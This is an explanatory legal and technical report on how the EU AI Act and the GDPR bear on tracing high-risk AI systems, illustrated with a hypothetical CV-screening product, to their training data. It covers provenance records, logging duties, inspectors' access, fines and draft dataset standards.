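# Tracing high-risk AI systems to their training data under the EU AI Act and the GDPR

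## The two laws, and what it means to trace a model to its data

AI systems that rank job applicants, score borrowers or read medical scans have mostly learned to do so from records of earlier applicants, borrowers and patients. Two European Union laws are relevant to those records. The AI Act regulates AI systems as products, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information about themselves. In the year the European Commission proposed the AI Act, *Tribuo* (Pocock, 2021), a paper on a machine-learning library from Oracle Labs, described one of the coming duties as a requirement that all "high-risk" models "can be traced back to their training data".

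Whether that is right depends on what "traced" means. Pocock's footnote leads to the Commission's general web page on AI policy, not to an article of the proposal. In its 2026 wording, that page lists seven duties for high-risk systems. One is "logging of activity to ensure traceability of results", which concerns a system's outputs. Others require good datasets and detailed documentation. None requires a path from a model back to its training data. Because a web summary can leave things out, this is a reason to check the reading against the law, but not yet to reject it.

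### What a model takes from its training data

A hypothetical company sells CV-screening software that scores each job application, and recruiters call the top scorers first. To build it, the company collected 800,000 past applications from 40 employers, along with each employer's decisions on whom to interview. It also bought 200,000 profiles from a data broker, a firm that gathers and sells information about people. Each profile shows a person's career and the job it led to. To interpret written text, the software uses a language model from another company, which trained the model on a vast body of text that it chose itself.

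The million records are the training set. The model is a mathematical function: a CV goes in as a list of numbers and a score comes out. Inside the function sit other numbers, its parameters, and training consists of adjusting them. Write f(x; θ) for the score that a model with parameters θ gives to application x, and y for the outcome on file. Training searches for the θ that makes the average error small:

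average error = (1/n) × Σ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here n is the number of records, the sum runs over all of them, and L measures how far a score is from the recorded outcome. The usual procedure takes a small batch of records, computes the direction to move each parameter to reduce the error on that batch, moves every parameter a little, and repeats this many thousands of times.

So each record pushes on a great many parameters at once, and each parameter ends up as a blend of pushes from a great many records. The finished file holds numbers, with no field to show whose CV moved which one. The company could delete all million records the next day and the software would go on scoring applicants. (A few older methods do store some of their training examples inside the model. The neural networks behind language models have no such store, although they can retain passages of their training text all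 the same.)

The AI Act defines its terms along the same lines. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the current law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 3 defines training data as data used for training a system "through fitting its learnable parameters". The Act separately defines validation data, which developers use to tune the settings that training does not fit, and testing data, which are used for an independent check before sale. If the company held back 50,000 applications for testing, those would not be training data under the Act, though they would still be real people's CVs.

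The Act also applies its high-risk label to systems, whereas Pocock wrote about models. The CV screener contains at least two models, the language model and the scoring model on top of it, along with ordinary code such as a cut-off that hides low-scoring applications from recruiters. Even a complete account of the million records would not cover the language model's training data.

### A product law and a rights law

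The AI Act is modelled on the EU's product safety rules. According to The Global Legal Post's *European Union*, lawmakers saw AI as an engineering technique that manufacturers embed in products, and they turned to the rules the EU had long used to control which products enter its market. The provider of a high-risk AI system must therefore carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and give it a CE marking, which toys also carry. National market surveillance authorities police the systems on sale. Most AI systems don't have to go through this procedure. The Act bans a short list of practices, imposes disclosure duties on systems such as chatbots, and applies its strictest product rules only to high-risk systems. The Commission's page gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk system.

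Under Article 3, a provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The screening company is therefore a provider. An employer that hired contractors to build a screener for its own use under its own name would also be one. A deployer uses a system in its own work, so the employers who buy the software are deployers. The maker of the language model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which can do many tasks and which others use to build their own systems. Separate rules for such models have applied since August 2025.

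Article 1 of the GDPR, in the European Union's *GDPR recitals and articles* (2017), states that the law protects people's fundamental rights and freedoms, above all their right to have their personal data protected. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, called the data subject. The definition, as given in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter I*, is broad enough to cover people whom someone can identify "directly or indirectly", by a name or number but also by factors specific to their economic, cultural or social identity. Removing the name from a CV may therefore leave the applicant identifiable, since a past employer, a graduation year and a home town can be enough to pick out one person.

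Duties under the GDPR fall mainly on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data. The screening company chose to train a model on the million records, so it is the controller for that use. Each of the 40 employers is the controller of its own hiring files, and the broker is the controller of the profiles it gathers and sells. The broker may be the only party that knows where a fifth of the training set came from, although it is neither a provider nor a deployer of the screener. The GDPR could still apply to the broker if its office were outside Europe, because the law extends to organisations abroad that monitor people's behaviour within the Union, as set out in *Chapter I* from Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD.

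The two laws also start to apply at different times. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, but the finished product must later meet requirements about how its maker built it. The GDPR covers collecting an application, storing it, cleaning it and training on it, because each step is processing of personal data, whether or not a product results. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact apart from two special provisions, one on using sensitive data to detect bias and one on supervised test environments.

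This difference in design affects who can ask for a trace. An inspector who wants to know what data went into the screener would turn first to the AI Act. A woman who applied to one of the 40 employers in 2019 and wonders whether that data includes her CV would turn to the GDPR.

### From White Paper to start dates

In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper, a consultation document on policy ideas, which suggested that AI for recruitment should always count as high-risk. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and announced it in a press release, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021). Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 9 December 2023, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The two institutions then amended it through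 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026.

That amendment postponed the high-risk duties. For stand-alone systems, such as the CV screener and other tools for hiring, education or credit scoring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems embedded in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Recital 2 of the amending Regulation attributes the change to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that are to assess conformity. As the law firm Cooley explains, companies would otherwise have had to prove compliance before the benchmarks for it were finished.

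Under the amended Article 111(2), high-risk systems on sale before their start date come under the Act only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that launches its screener in 2026 and leaves the design alone might therefore sell it to private employers for years without owing the high-risk duties. It is less clear whether retraining the same design every spring on new applications counts as such a change. This uncertainty matters for tracing because retraining changes the data behind the model.

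None of this postpones the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Whatever it demands of the screening company, it demands now.

### Provenance, lineage and five links

Engineers often use "provenance" and "lineage" as synonyms. Pocock, for example, calls the "history or creation path" of a piece of data its "provenance or lineage". Separating the two helps with the legal question. Provenance is where data came from, who collected it, how, and for what purpose. For example, 20,000 of the applications came from a hospital group, which gathered them through its careers site to fill its own vacancies. Lineage is the sequence of processing steps that turned source data into a training set and then a model. In this case, the company removed duplicates, cut out photographs, translated the Polish CVs into English, and trained the model on the result.

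A company can have a record of where its data came from without a record of what it did to that data, or the reverse. If the broker never disclosed how it got its profiles, the screening company may have a complete log of everything it did to them and still not know whether the people in them were aware their data was being collected. Or it might have a careful contract with every employer but be unable to tell which version of the cleaned files went into the model, because an engineer overwrote them without noting it.

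Traceability is the ability to follow a link between two things, and the word means little unless both are named. The official texts have not always named them. The White Paper called for records that would allow "actions or decisions" by AI systems to be "traced back and verified", which starts from an output. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 proposal lists "documentation and traceability" among the requirements for high-risk systems, but does not specify there what should be traceable to what. The word could refer to at least five links between a system's output and the people in its data.

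1. From the system to its dataset versions. Which exact files did the company use to train the release now on sale? It can answer if it kept a dataset manifest, a fixed list of the files or records in a training run, usually with a cryptographic hash of each. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters so much as a comma.

2. From a dataset to its sources. Who supplied these records, how did they collect them, and what did they tell the applicants? The answers sit in contracts, privacy notices and the memories of other organisations. If the broker kept no record of them, no logging on the company's side can make up for it.

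3. From a record to a person. The woman who applied in 2019 asks whether the company trained on her CV. Someone has to find her row among a million, perhaps after the company has stripped out names, and perhaps under an old surname or in two copies, one from the employer and one from the broker.

4. From the model's parameters to a person. Suppose the company finds her row and deletes it. The parameters stay as they were, and they may or may not hold something about her that a determined outsider could recover. The company's files cannot settle this. It would have to run tests on the model itself.

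5. From a single output to the training examples behind it. The screener gives a new applicant 31 out of 100, and he asks which past records pulled the score down. There is no entry to look up, because every parameter that produced the score is a blend. The natural way to make his question precise is to ask how the score would differ had a given record never been in the training set, and for a large model researchers can usually only estimate that.

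Success on one link does not guarantee success on the next. A company that removes names to protect privacy keeps its manifest intact, since the hashes cover whatever files it trained on, but makes it harder to find the 2019 applicant's data. A company that can find her row at once may still be unable to tell whether it affected the score of the man who got 31. The links also lead to different people. The man has a complaint about a decision, though his own data may never have been in the training set, while the applicant may never have been scored by the screener.

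The logs on the Commission's web page fit none of the five. A log can link the score of 31 to a date, an input and a software version, which is a useful start, but it does not link the score to the training data.

Pocock most likely meant the link from a model to its datasets. The library in his paper records in each model where it loaded the training data from, along with a hash of that data. These records identify the files but do not by themselves show who collected them or whose CVs they contain. A job applicant who read the same sentence could reasonably expect to learn both.

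## Why regulators want high-risk systems traceable to their training data

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues for keeping records of training data because many AI systems are opaque and complex, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether they obey the law. Records of the data and the training methods would let an inspector trace a problematic decision back and verify it. Having to keep these records may also lead developers to consider the rules early, while the design is still easy to change.

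Opacity and complexity are separate problems. The CV screener's scoring model is opaque because even its makers can't follow how it turns a CV into a score of 31. The screener as a whole is complex because it combines a language model, a scoring model and a cut-off rule, which might each work as intended but together hide good candidates from recruiters.

Commission staff used hiring as an example in their 2021 impact assessment of the proposed AI Act. To decide whether a rejection was discriminatory, an authority must work out how the employer made the decision, but no rule then required the makers or users of AI systems to keep documentation that would show this. The rejected applicant is in a worse position, since he may not know that software scored him.

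In its opinion on the White Paper, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2020), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, doubted that these problems were specific to AI. It pointed out that other large-scale data processing can be just as complex, and asked the Commission to show which gap in the law each risk exposed. That is a fair challenge to the need for a new law, but it doesn't make records less useful. The Commission's staff partly answered it by noting that existing law on fundamental rights placed most of the burden on whoever used a system and often left out the company that built it. An employer could therefore be held responsible for a screening tool trained on data it had never seen.

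### What developers would have had to keep

Under the White Paper's plan, developers of high-risk systems would keep accurate records about the datasets they used for training and testing, including the main characteristics of the data and how they selected the datasets. They would also document their programming and their methods of training, testing and validation, including what the model was supposed to optimise. "In certain justified cases", they would also keep "the data sets themselves".

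For the CV screener, the records might show that most of the applications came from large employers in three countries. The documentation would show that the model predicts whom an employer interviewed, not who would do the job well. The datasets would be the million CVs and profiles. An inspector would need the CVs to check something the company had never thought to record, such as how often employers interviewed people with a gap in their careers. The Commission didn't explain which cases would justify keeping the datasets.

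Developers would keep this material for a "limited, reasonable time period" and hand it over on request, with protection for trade secrets where necessary. The European Commission also suggested that assessors might check the datasets before a system went on sale. If the data fell short, the developer might have to retrain the system in the EU.

Most respondents to the public consultation favoured record-keeping, but less strongly than the other proposed requirements. About 55% called it very important, compared with 62% for the quality of training data and 72% for clear liability and safety rules. The recitals of the 2021 proposal, which explain the reasons for its articles, kept the argument for records but no longer mentioned storing the datasets. Recital 46, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, describes information on how developers built a system as "essential to verify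 compliance" and calls for records of the data, training and testing.

### What the records are for

One purpose is to find discrimination that begins in the data. The White Paper gives the example of a system that works poorly for women because its developers trained it mainly on data from men. Recital 44 of the proposal therefore says training data should be relevant and representative of the people the system will be used on. Recital 36 warns that hiring systems may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination against women, older workers and others.

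A second purpose is to check that the developer obtained the data lawfully, since even a perfectly representative dataset can be unlawful. The White Paper has little on lawfulness and leaves it largely to the GDPR, under which the screening company would have to justify its use of the broker's 200,000 profiles.

Records might also help people seek redress. The Commission worried that someone harmed by an AI system would lack the evidence to build a court case and so have weaker protection than someone harmed by an older technology. Recital 38 warns that a poorly documented AI system used in policing could hamper a suspect's defence.

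The final reason is the GDPR's accountability principle. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for following the law's basic principles, such as lawfulness, fairness and accuracy, and for being able to demonstrate that it does. In reply to the Commission's worry that outsiders can't verify AI decisions, the EDPS cited this principle, which requires the controller to supply the proof. The Scottish Government's consultation response, *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, similarly described the proposed record-keeping as an extension of GDPR accountability.

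### Does knowing the data explain a decision?

The Scottish officials thought that making developers retain training data might often do little for an audit, because a neural network's decisions reflect that data "in indirect and complex ways". This is a strong objection when the audit concerns a single decision, and whether researchers can get around it is a technical question discussed later. But many of the faults that worry regulators affect whole groups of people, and an investigator can find the source of such a fault without linking any one score to any one record.

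One well-documented example is commercial software that American hospitals used to pick out patients for extra care, which did not take race as an input. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the software using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital. They also knew what its makers had trained it to predict. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

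The problem came from the outcome used in the training data. The software predicted each patient's cost as a proxy for how ill they were, but the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. To test this explanation, the team trained its own models on the same patients and changed only the outcome. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-scoring group when a model predicted cost, and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

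The CV screener could have the same flaw. If the 40 employers tended to pass over mothers returning to work, a model trained to predict interviews would learn to do the same. To detect this, an inspector would need to know what the outcome column meant and who had filled it in. A hash of the files or a count of the women in the dataset would not reveal it. The Commission's expert group on AI had already included data gathering and labelling as part of traceability, in a passage that the EDPS quoted.

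An algorithm can produce a skewed outcome for reasons other than its training data. In *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker studied an online advertisement for careers in science and technology that ran in 191 countries, with settings meant to reach men and women alike. Over 20% more men than women saw it. Women who saw it were more likely than men to click on it, which is evidence against the idea that the algorithm had learned from past behaviour that women ignore such advertisements. The gap also did not follow differences in how countries treat women at work. Price explains the gap better. Other advertisers pay more to reach young women, so an algorithm that buys the cheapest views will show a neutral advertisement to more men.

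Searching the training data would not have revealed the cause of that gap. The episode weakens any claim that tracing a system to its data is enough, but it supports the White Paper's wider list, which included a record of what the system optimises, the fact that mattered most in both studies.

### Could regulators test the outputs instead?

If a system's results are discriminatory, a regulator might simply measure them. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which the White Paper cites as evidence of bias, did this without access to the developers' data. The researchers tested three commercial products that classified people by gender, using 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time.

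Output tests can also clear a company. In 2019 a software developer complained that the Apple credit card was sexist. The EDPS used the case to illustrate why claims of fairness should be verifiable, since the lender's system was too complex for the lender to prove its innocence. New York's financial regulator later used data on nearly 400,000 applicants to compare how the lender had treated similar ones, and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

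Testing outputs is a serious alternative to inspecting data for discrimination, and in some ways a better one, because it measures the harm directly. But Buolamwini and Gebru could measure errors because they knew the right answer for every photograph, and nobody knows how the applicants whom a screener rejected would have done in the job. An inspector could instead submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, but would then catch only the kinds of bias someone had thought to test for. The company also can't tell from a gap in the scores what to fix. The hospital researchers could propose a remedy because they knew which outcome the software predicted.

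Testing scores is even less help in finding out how the broker obtained its profiles. According to Recital 43 of the proposal, "no other less trade restrictive measures are reasonably available" than the package of requirements that includes data quality and record-keeping. That claim is convincing for the lawfulness of data but less so for discrimination, where the sensible course is to both test scores and trace the training data.

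### Will anyone read the file?

Documenting a system can become a matter of filling in templates, especially if regulators lack the means to check the documents. In a 2020 survey cited by the EDPS, most national data protection authorities said they had insufficient staff, money and technical means. The Commission also acknowledged in the White Paper that market surveillance authorities might lack the technical capability to inspect AI systems.

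Files on training data are worth keeping even if most go unread, because nobody can later recreate details such as the version of the cleaned CVs that an engineer overwrote. But a company writes its own description of its data and has an incentive to make it flattering. The EDPS therefore wanted inspectors to go beyond checking documents, for instance by looking at the tests that developers had run on their training data. The best argument for the White Paper's abandoned idea of keeping some datasets is probably that it is hard to check a description against data that no longer exist.

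The Commission's fourth step, that record-keeping makes developers take the rules seriously early on, has the least support. The White Paper says only that it "may" do so and offers no evidence. The effect is plausible, because a manager who must record where the broker's profiles came from will at least discover that nobody knows. But a manager who expects no inspection could write "supplied by a third party" without investigating further.

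### Cost, secrecy and moving targets

A study for the Commission by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies put the cost of meeting five requirements, including human oversight and robustness, at 17% of total AI investment costs (DataGuidance, *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*). For a system costing €170,000 to develop, the study estimated about €2,800 for the training-data requirement and €4,400 for documentation and record-keeping, together roughly 4% of the development cost. A company that already keeps good records would pay less.

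Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, added to this the cost of a quality management system, meaning a company's formal procedures for controlling how it makes its products. Setting one up costs hundreds of thousands of euros, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Commission staff said including this cost was misleading because most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system. That seems more likely to be true of a medical device maker than of a start-up selling CV software. Neither side's figures show whether traceability is worth the money. The study for the Commission calculated only the costs of compliance, as the UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* points out, and put no value on catching a discriminatory system before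 sale.

Trade secrets are a more manageable problem. The Scottish officials expected that handing over training data would raise the same difficulties as handing over source code, and that protecting confidentiality might be hard in practice. The EDPS regarded trade secrets as "a partial defence", available only as far as strictly necessary. A company can also show a dataset to an inspector bound to secrecy without making it public. However, the rejected applicant may then never see the evidence himself and has to hope that an authority takes up his case.

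The Scottish Government also noted that some systems keep learning while in use, which makes their training data "a moving target". For a screening tool that its developer retrains every year, a fixed copy of the data for each release would be enough. A system that adjusts itself after every decision would need a running log of what it learned from and when. For very large models, the volume of data alone could make keeping all of it disproportionate.

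The strongest objection to retaining training data is privacy. A company that keeps a million CVs in case a regulator wants to inspect them is storing the work histories of people, most of whom applied for a job years ago and do not know the company still has their CVs.

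## What the AI Act requires the provider to record

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to use suitable methods to manage the system's training data, describe the data in writing, and keep the description for ten years. The White Paper also suggested keeping some of the datasets, but the Act's duties do not include this.

### Handling, describing and keeping

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* lists eight subjects that the screening company's data governance must cover. Point (b) is about provenance and covers how the company collected its data, where the data originated and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. Point (c) is about lineage and covers labelling, cleaning, updating and other preparation. Point (d) is about assumptions about what the data measure. For the CV screener, the assumption to examine is that an invitation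 to interview marks a good candidate. The other points deal with design choices, the amount of data needed, bias, and gaps in the data.

The European Commission's *Article 11* requires a provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. Article 10 regulates what the provider does but mentions no document.

Annex IV of the AI Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. Point 2(d) requires, "where relevant", datasheets, which are structured descriptions of the training datasets. Each must state the data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, and explain how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data. The Act doesn't define provenance or prescribe a layout for datasheets.

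The provenance requirement applies to datasets, not to the individual records in them. A datasheet stating that 20,000 applications came from a hospital group's careers site meets the wording without naming any applicant. Annex IV is stricter about tests than about training data. Test reports must be dated and signed by whoever is responsible, but the Act requires no signature, file list or hash for the training set.

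The European Commission's *Article 17* also requires a provider to have a quality management system with written procedures for every stage of data management, including acquisition, labelling, storage, filtering and retention. Besides describing how it cleaned the CVs, as Annex IV requires, the company would therefore have to adopt a storage procedure, which might have stopped the engineer from overwriting the cleaned version.

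The provider must keep its paperwork available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* lists five items: the technical documentation, the quality management documents, any changes that an outside assessor approved, that assessor's decisions, and the provider's declaration that the system complies. The list does not include training data. Each member state must also decide how these documents will stay available if a provider goes bankrupt.

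### From the proposal to the law

The European Commission's original proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), already contained most of these duties. The clauses on training data changed as follows.

| Subject | 2021 proposal | Law as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance, Article 10(2) | Covers data collection, with no mention of origin or purpose | Covers collection, origin and, for personal data, original purpose |
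| Bias, Article 10(2) | Examine the data for possible bias | Examine the data, then detect, prevent and mitigate bias |
| Data quality, Article 10(3) | Relevant, representative, free of errors and complete | Relevant, sufficiently representative, and as error-free and complete as possible |
| Datasheets, Annex IV | Provenance, scope and main characteristics | The same, plus a general description |
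| Data management, Article 17 | From collection to retention | The same, plus acquisition |
| Keeping documents | Ten years (Article 50) | Ten years (Article 18) |
| Authorities' access to datasets | Full access (Article 64) | Full access, where relevant and necessary (Article 74) |
| Authorities' access to source code | Where necessary, on a reasoned request | The same, but only after other checks have fallen short |
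| Maximum fine for breaking the data rules | €30 million or 6% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

Pocock's 2021 reading therefore had some basis. An annex to the proposal required providers to record the provenance of their training datasets, but the proposal never required them to make a model traceable to individual records.

Lawmakers made the duty on provenance more specific and reduced the maximum penalty. The Commission had placed breaches of Article 10 in the highest tier of fines, alongside banned practices, but the final law puts them in the same tier as most other breaches. Lawmakers also softened the wording on data quality. This was probably unavoidable, since no company could guarantee that a million CVs written by applicants were free of errors.

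### Why the original purpose matters

Article 10 of the proposal included neither the origin of the data nor the original purpose of collecting them. According to Recital 67, the purpose was added because openness about it should make it easier to comply with data protection law.

The relevant part of that law is the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation. Under Article 5(1)(b), a controller may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not go on to use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Article 6(4) lists what to consider in judging a new use:

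- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of the collection, including what relationship the person had with the controller
- how sensitive the data are
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes

The controller doesn't need this test if the person has consented to the new use, or if a law that meets the GDPR's conditions provides for it.

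The hospital group collected its 20,000 applications to fill its own vacancies. Passing them to a software company that builds a product for other employers serves a different purpose. Someone applying for a nursing post is unlikely to expect this, and a CV can reveal a disability or trade union membership. In the group's favour, training on an application does not lead to a decision about the person who wrote it, and the group could have replaced the names with codes. The argument that the new purpose is compatible with the original one still looks weak, unless the careers site told applicants about such a use.

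Article 10(2)(b) requires the company to deal with the original purpose of the data collection in its data governance, but not to show that training is compatible with that purpose. An AI Act inspector who reads "collected to fill the group's own vacancies" may have no objection under Article 10, while a data protection authority could treat the same words as a reason to investigate. An honest entry can become evidence against the company under the GDPR, which gives the company a motive to write a vague one.

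### The entry for the CV screener

A provenance entry for two of the company's 41 suppliers might look like this.

| | Hospital group | Data broker |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | 20,000 applications from 2016 to 2024, with interview decisions | 200,000 career profiles |
| Who collected the data | The group, through its careers site | Unknown |
| Original purpose | To fill the group's own vacancies | Unknown |
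| How the company obtained them | Supply contract, March 2025 | Purchase, June 2025 |
| Selection | All applications for permanent posts | Profiles showing at least two jobs |
| Outcome label | Whether a recruiter invited the applicant to interview | The job that the career led to |
| Preparation | Removed duplicates and photographs; translated Polish CVs into English | Removed duplicates |
| Known gaps | Few applicants over 60 | No source, and no date of collection |

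The other 39 employers would need similar columns, unless the company could fairly describe several of them together. The sheet already shows that the two sets of records have different outcomes, which a test of the scores would not show. If the woman who applied in 2019 applied to the hospital group, the sheet would show that the training set included applications from that year, but not whether it included hers.

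### Logs trace the system in use

Article 12 uses the word "traceability" for a different kind of record, the event log. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, to ensure "a level of traceability of the functioning" of the system. The logs are meant to help people spot risks and major changes, and to help the provider and deployer monitor the system in use. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, reports that such logs typically hold inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors. It argues that this is insufficient because the logs leave out how people and the system worked together.

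The log might show which release of the screener gave the man his score of 31, but not what data that release was trained on.

Summaries of the Act often merge the two duties. For example, aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, lists "backtracking to used training data" and unique identifiers for datasets among the ways to comply with Article 12. This is sound engineering advice, because an investigator can trace a score to its datasets if the log gives the model version and the technical documentation gives the datasets behind each version. But Article 12 covers only the log, so a company that logged every score perfectly could still be in breach of Articles 10 and 11.

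According to the same guide, deployers must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, whereas providers must keep the documentation for ten years. If the man complains after a year, the employer may have lawfully deleted the log entry that shows which release scored him. The company would then have a good description of the data behind every release but no certain way to tell which description applied to him.

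### Who checks the file

The company assesses the CV screener itself before putting it on sale, and no outside inspection is required. Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, including hiring. Among systems for these uses, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, can currently require an outside assessment, as Recital 43 of the European Union's amending Regulation notes. Providers of the rest assess their own compliance under Annex VI. The company checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its documentation against the Act's requirements, confirms that it built the screener as it has described, and signs the declaration of conformity.

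A system that reads medical scans may face a stricter check, because the rules on medical devices often require assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives a notified body full access to the training, validation and testing datasets where it needs them. The body can also demand more evidence or run its own tests. If all other reasonable means fail, it can obtain the trained model, including the relevant parameters. When a system fails the assessment because of its training data, the notified body must explain what was wrong with the data. The provider must retrain the system before applying again, a remedy the White Paper had suggested.

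After a system goes on sale, market surveillance authorities can investigate it. Article 74 of the AI Act gives them "full access" to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing datasets, where relevant and as far as their task requires. They may access these remotely, for instance through a software interface. To get the source code, they must make a reasoned request and show that they need the code to assess whether the system complies, and that tests based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

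An inspector can therefore get access to a million CVs more easily than to the company's code. This makes sense for finding discrimination, since the flaw in the hospital software came from the choice of outcome in its data. It also means the law protects a company's code more strictly than the work histories of the people in its training set, although the inspector must keep both confidential.

Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, has had sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also made the general-purpose model inside them, and for systems built into very large online platforms. The CV screener runs on another company's language model, so it would normally come under a national authority, but a similar tool built into LinkedIn would come under the AI Office. The Office can enter premises, copy data and, under the new Article 75a, order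 a company to keep any data and documents the Office considers necessary for its assessment.

National bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain the documentation. Under the amended Article 77, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the provider if necessary. The man who scored 31 has no right to obtain it under these provisions. He can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, which Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* summarises.

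A cautious company might still have an outside firm check its data. Recital 67 allows providers to use firms that offer certified services, including verification of data governance and dataset integrity. Since the Act lets the company assess its own compliance, a careful employer might ask for such a check before buying the screener.

### Fines

Article 16 lists providers' obligations, including those on data, documentation and quality management. Providers that break them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Springlex, *Article 99 Penalties*). The maximum for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority or notified body is lower, at €7.5 million or 1% (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*).

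For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. If the screening company has a turnover of €8 million, it could be fined up to €240,000 for having no provenance records and up to €80,000 for a misleading answer. A competitor with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million and €20 million for the same violations.

A company that has no source for the broker's profiles would be unwise to invent one rather than admit this, despite the much lower maximum fine for misleading an authority. False documentation probably also breaches Article 11, which carries the higher maximum, and the broker could expose the lie by answering one question.

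### A dataset standard in draft, and a shorter form

The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the Act it covers.

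The draft standard on training data is prEN 18284, *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a project record from the German standards institute, gives a start date of 5 September 2024 and describes requirements for creating and managing datasets, with ways to measure how representative, relevant, complete and correct they are. Davenport, convenor of the working group responsible, outlined the June 2025 draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The draft had sections on governance, raw data, annotations, and the release, maintenance, retirement and use in AI of datasets. The sections on release and maintenance could matter most for tracing, because the Act has no rules on versioning datasets.

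DIN still listed prEN 18284 as a planned document in August 2026. A fact sheet from the Luxembourg portal Portail Qualité lists the related standard on quality management as published under the number EN 18286:2026. The fact sheet also lists a 2024 technical report on data governance that can serve as guidance in the meantime.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European standards bodies in charge, decided to let AI standards skip the final formal vote if the earlier consultation of national members goes well. Comments from that consultation are then left for the next version, so the first version of the dataset standard may have known faults. Without the standard, the company must describe in its technical documentation how its own methods meet the requirements, and it can't be sure that an inspector will agree that they do.

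Smaller firms may fill in a simplified documentation form, which notified bodies must accept. The Commission has to produce the form, but the Act sets no deadline. The original Act offered it to small and medium-sized firms, and the 2026 amendment extended it to small mid-caps. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* describes these as enterprises with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. Firms may present the elements of Annex IV more simply but may not leave any out, so the form should still have a place for provenance. The amendment also lets small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies simplify parts of their quality management.

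### Three hard cases

The entry for the broker's 200,000 profiles has "unknown" in its two most important fields. The company could replace the first "unknown" with the broker's name, arguing that the data originated, as far as it is concerned, with the firm that sold them. The Act does not define "origin", so this argument might be accepted for a dataset of road temperatures, for example. It is much harder to defend for personal data, because the same clause covers the original purpose of collection, and the company can't know that purpose if it doesn't know who collected the data.

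Article 10 does not expressly ban data of unknown origin, but point (h) requires the company to identify gaps that prevent compliance and decide how to address them. It could press the broker for answers, buy profiles with a documented source, or train without them. Recording the gap and using the profiles anyway would be difficult to present as "appropriate" governance.

The company may struggle to make the broker answer. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of AI systems, models, "tools, services, components, or processes" to agree in writing on information and assistance. The list does not mention datasets. A broker could argue that it sold a file and owes no such help, while the company could reply that gathering profiles to order is a service. The company would be safer writing the duty into the contract before paying.

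Synthetic data are records generated by a computer program. Suppose the company finds too few women engineers in its training set and has a program write 50,000 artificial CVs to add more. Article 10 makes no exception for synthetic data, so the company must record the origin of these CVs too. At a minimum, it could name the program, its settings and the date. But if the program learned to write CVs from the million real ones, it may have copied their patterns, including the career gaps that employers used to penalise. The company can't properly examine the artificial CVs for bias without knowing what the program learned from, so the datasheet should name that source as well, although the Act doesn't explicitly require this. The company must record the original purpose of collection for the artificial CVs only if they are personal data, but it must always do so for the real CVs in its own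 training data.

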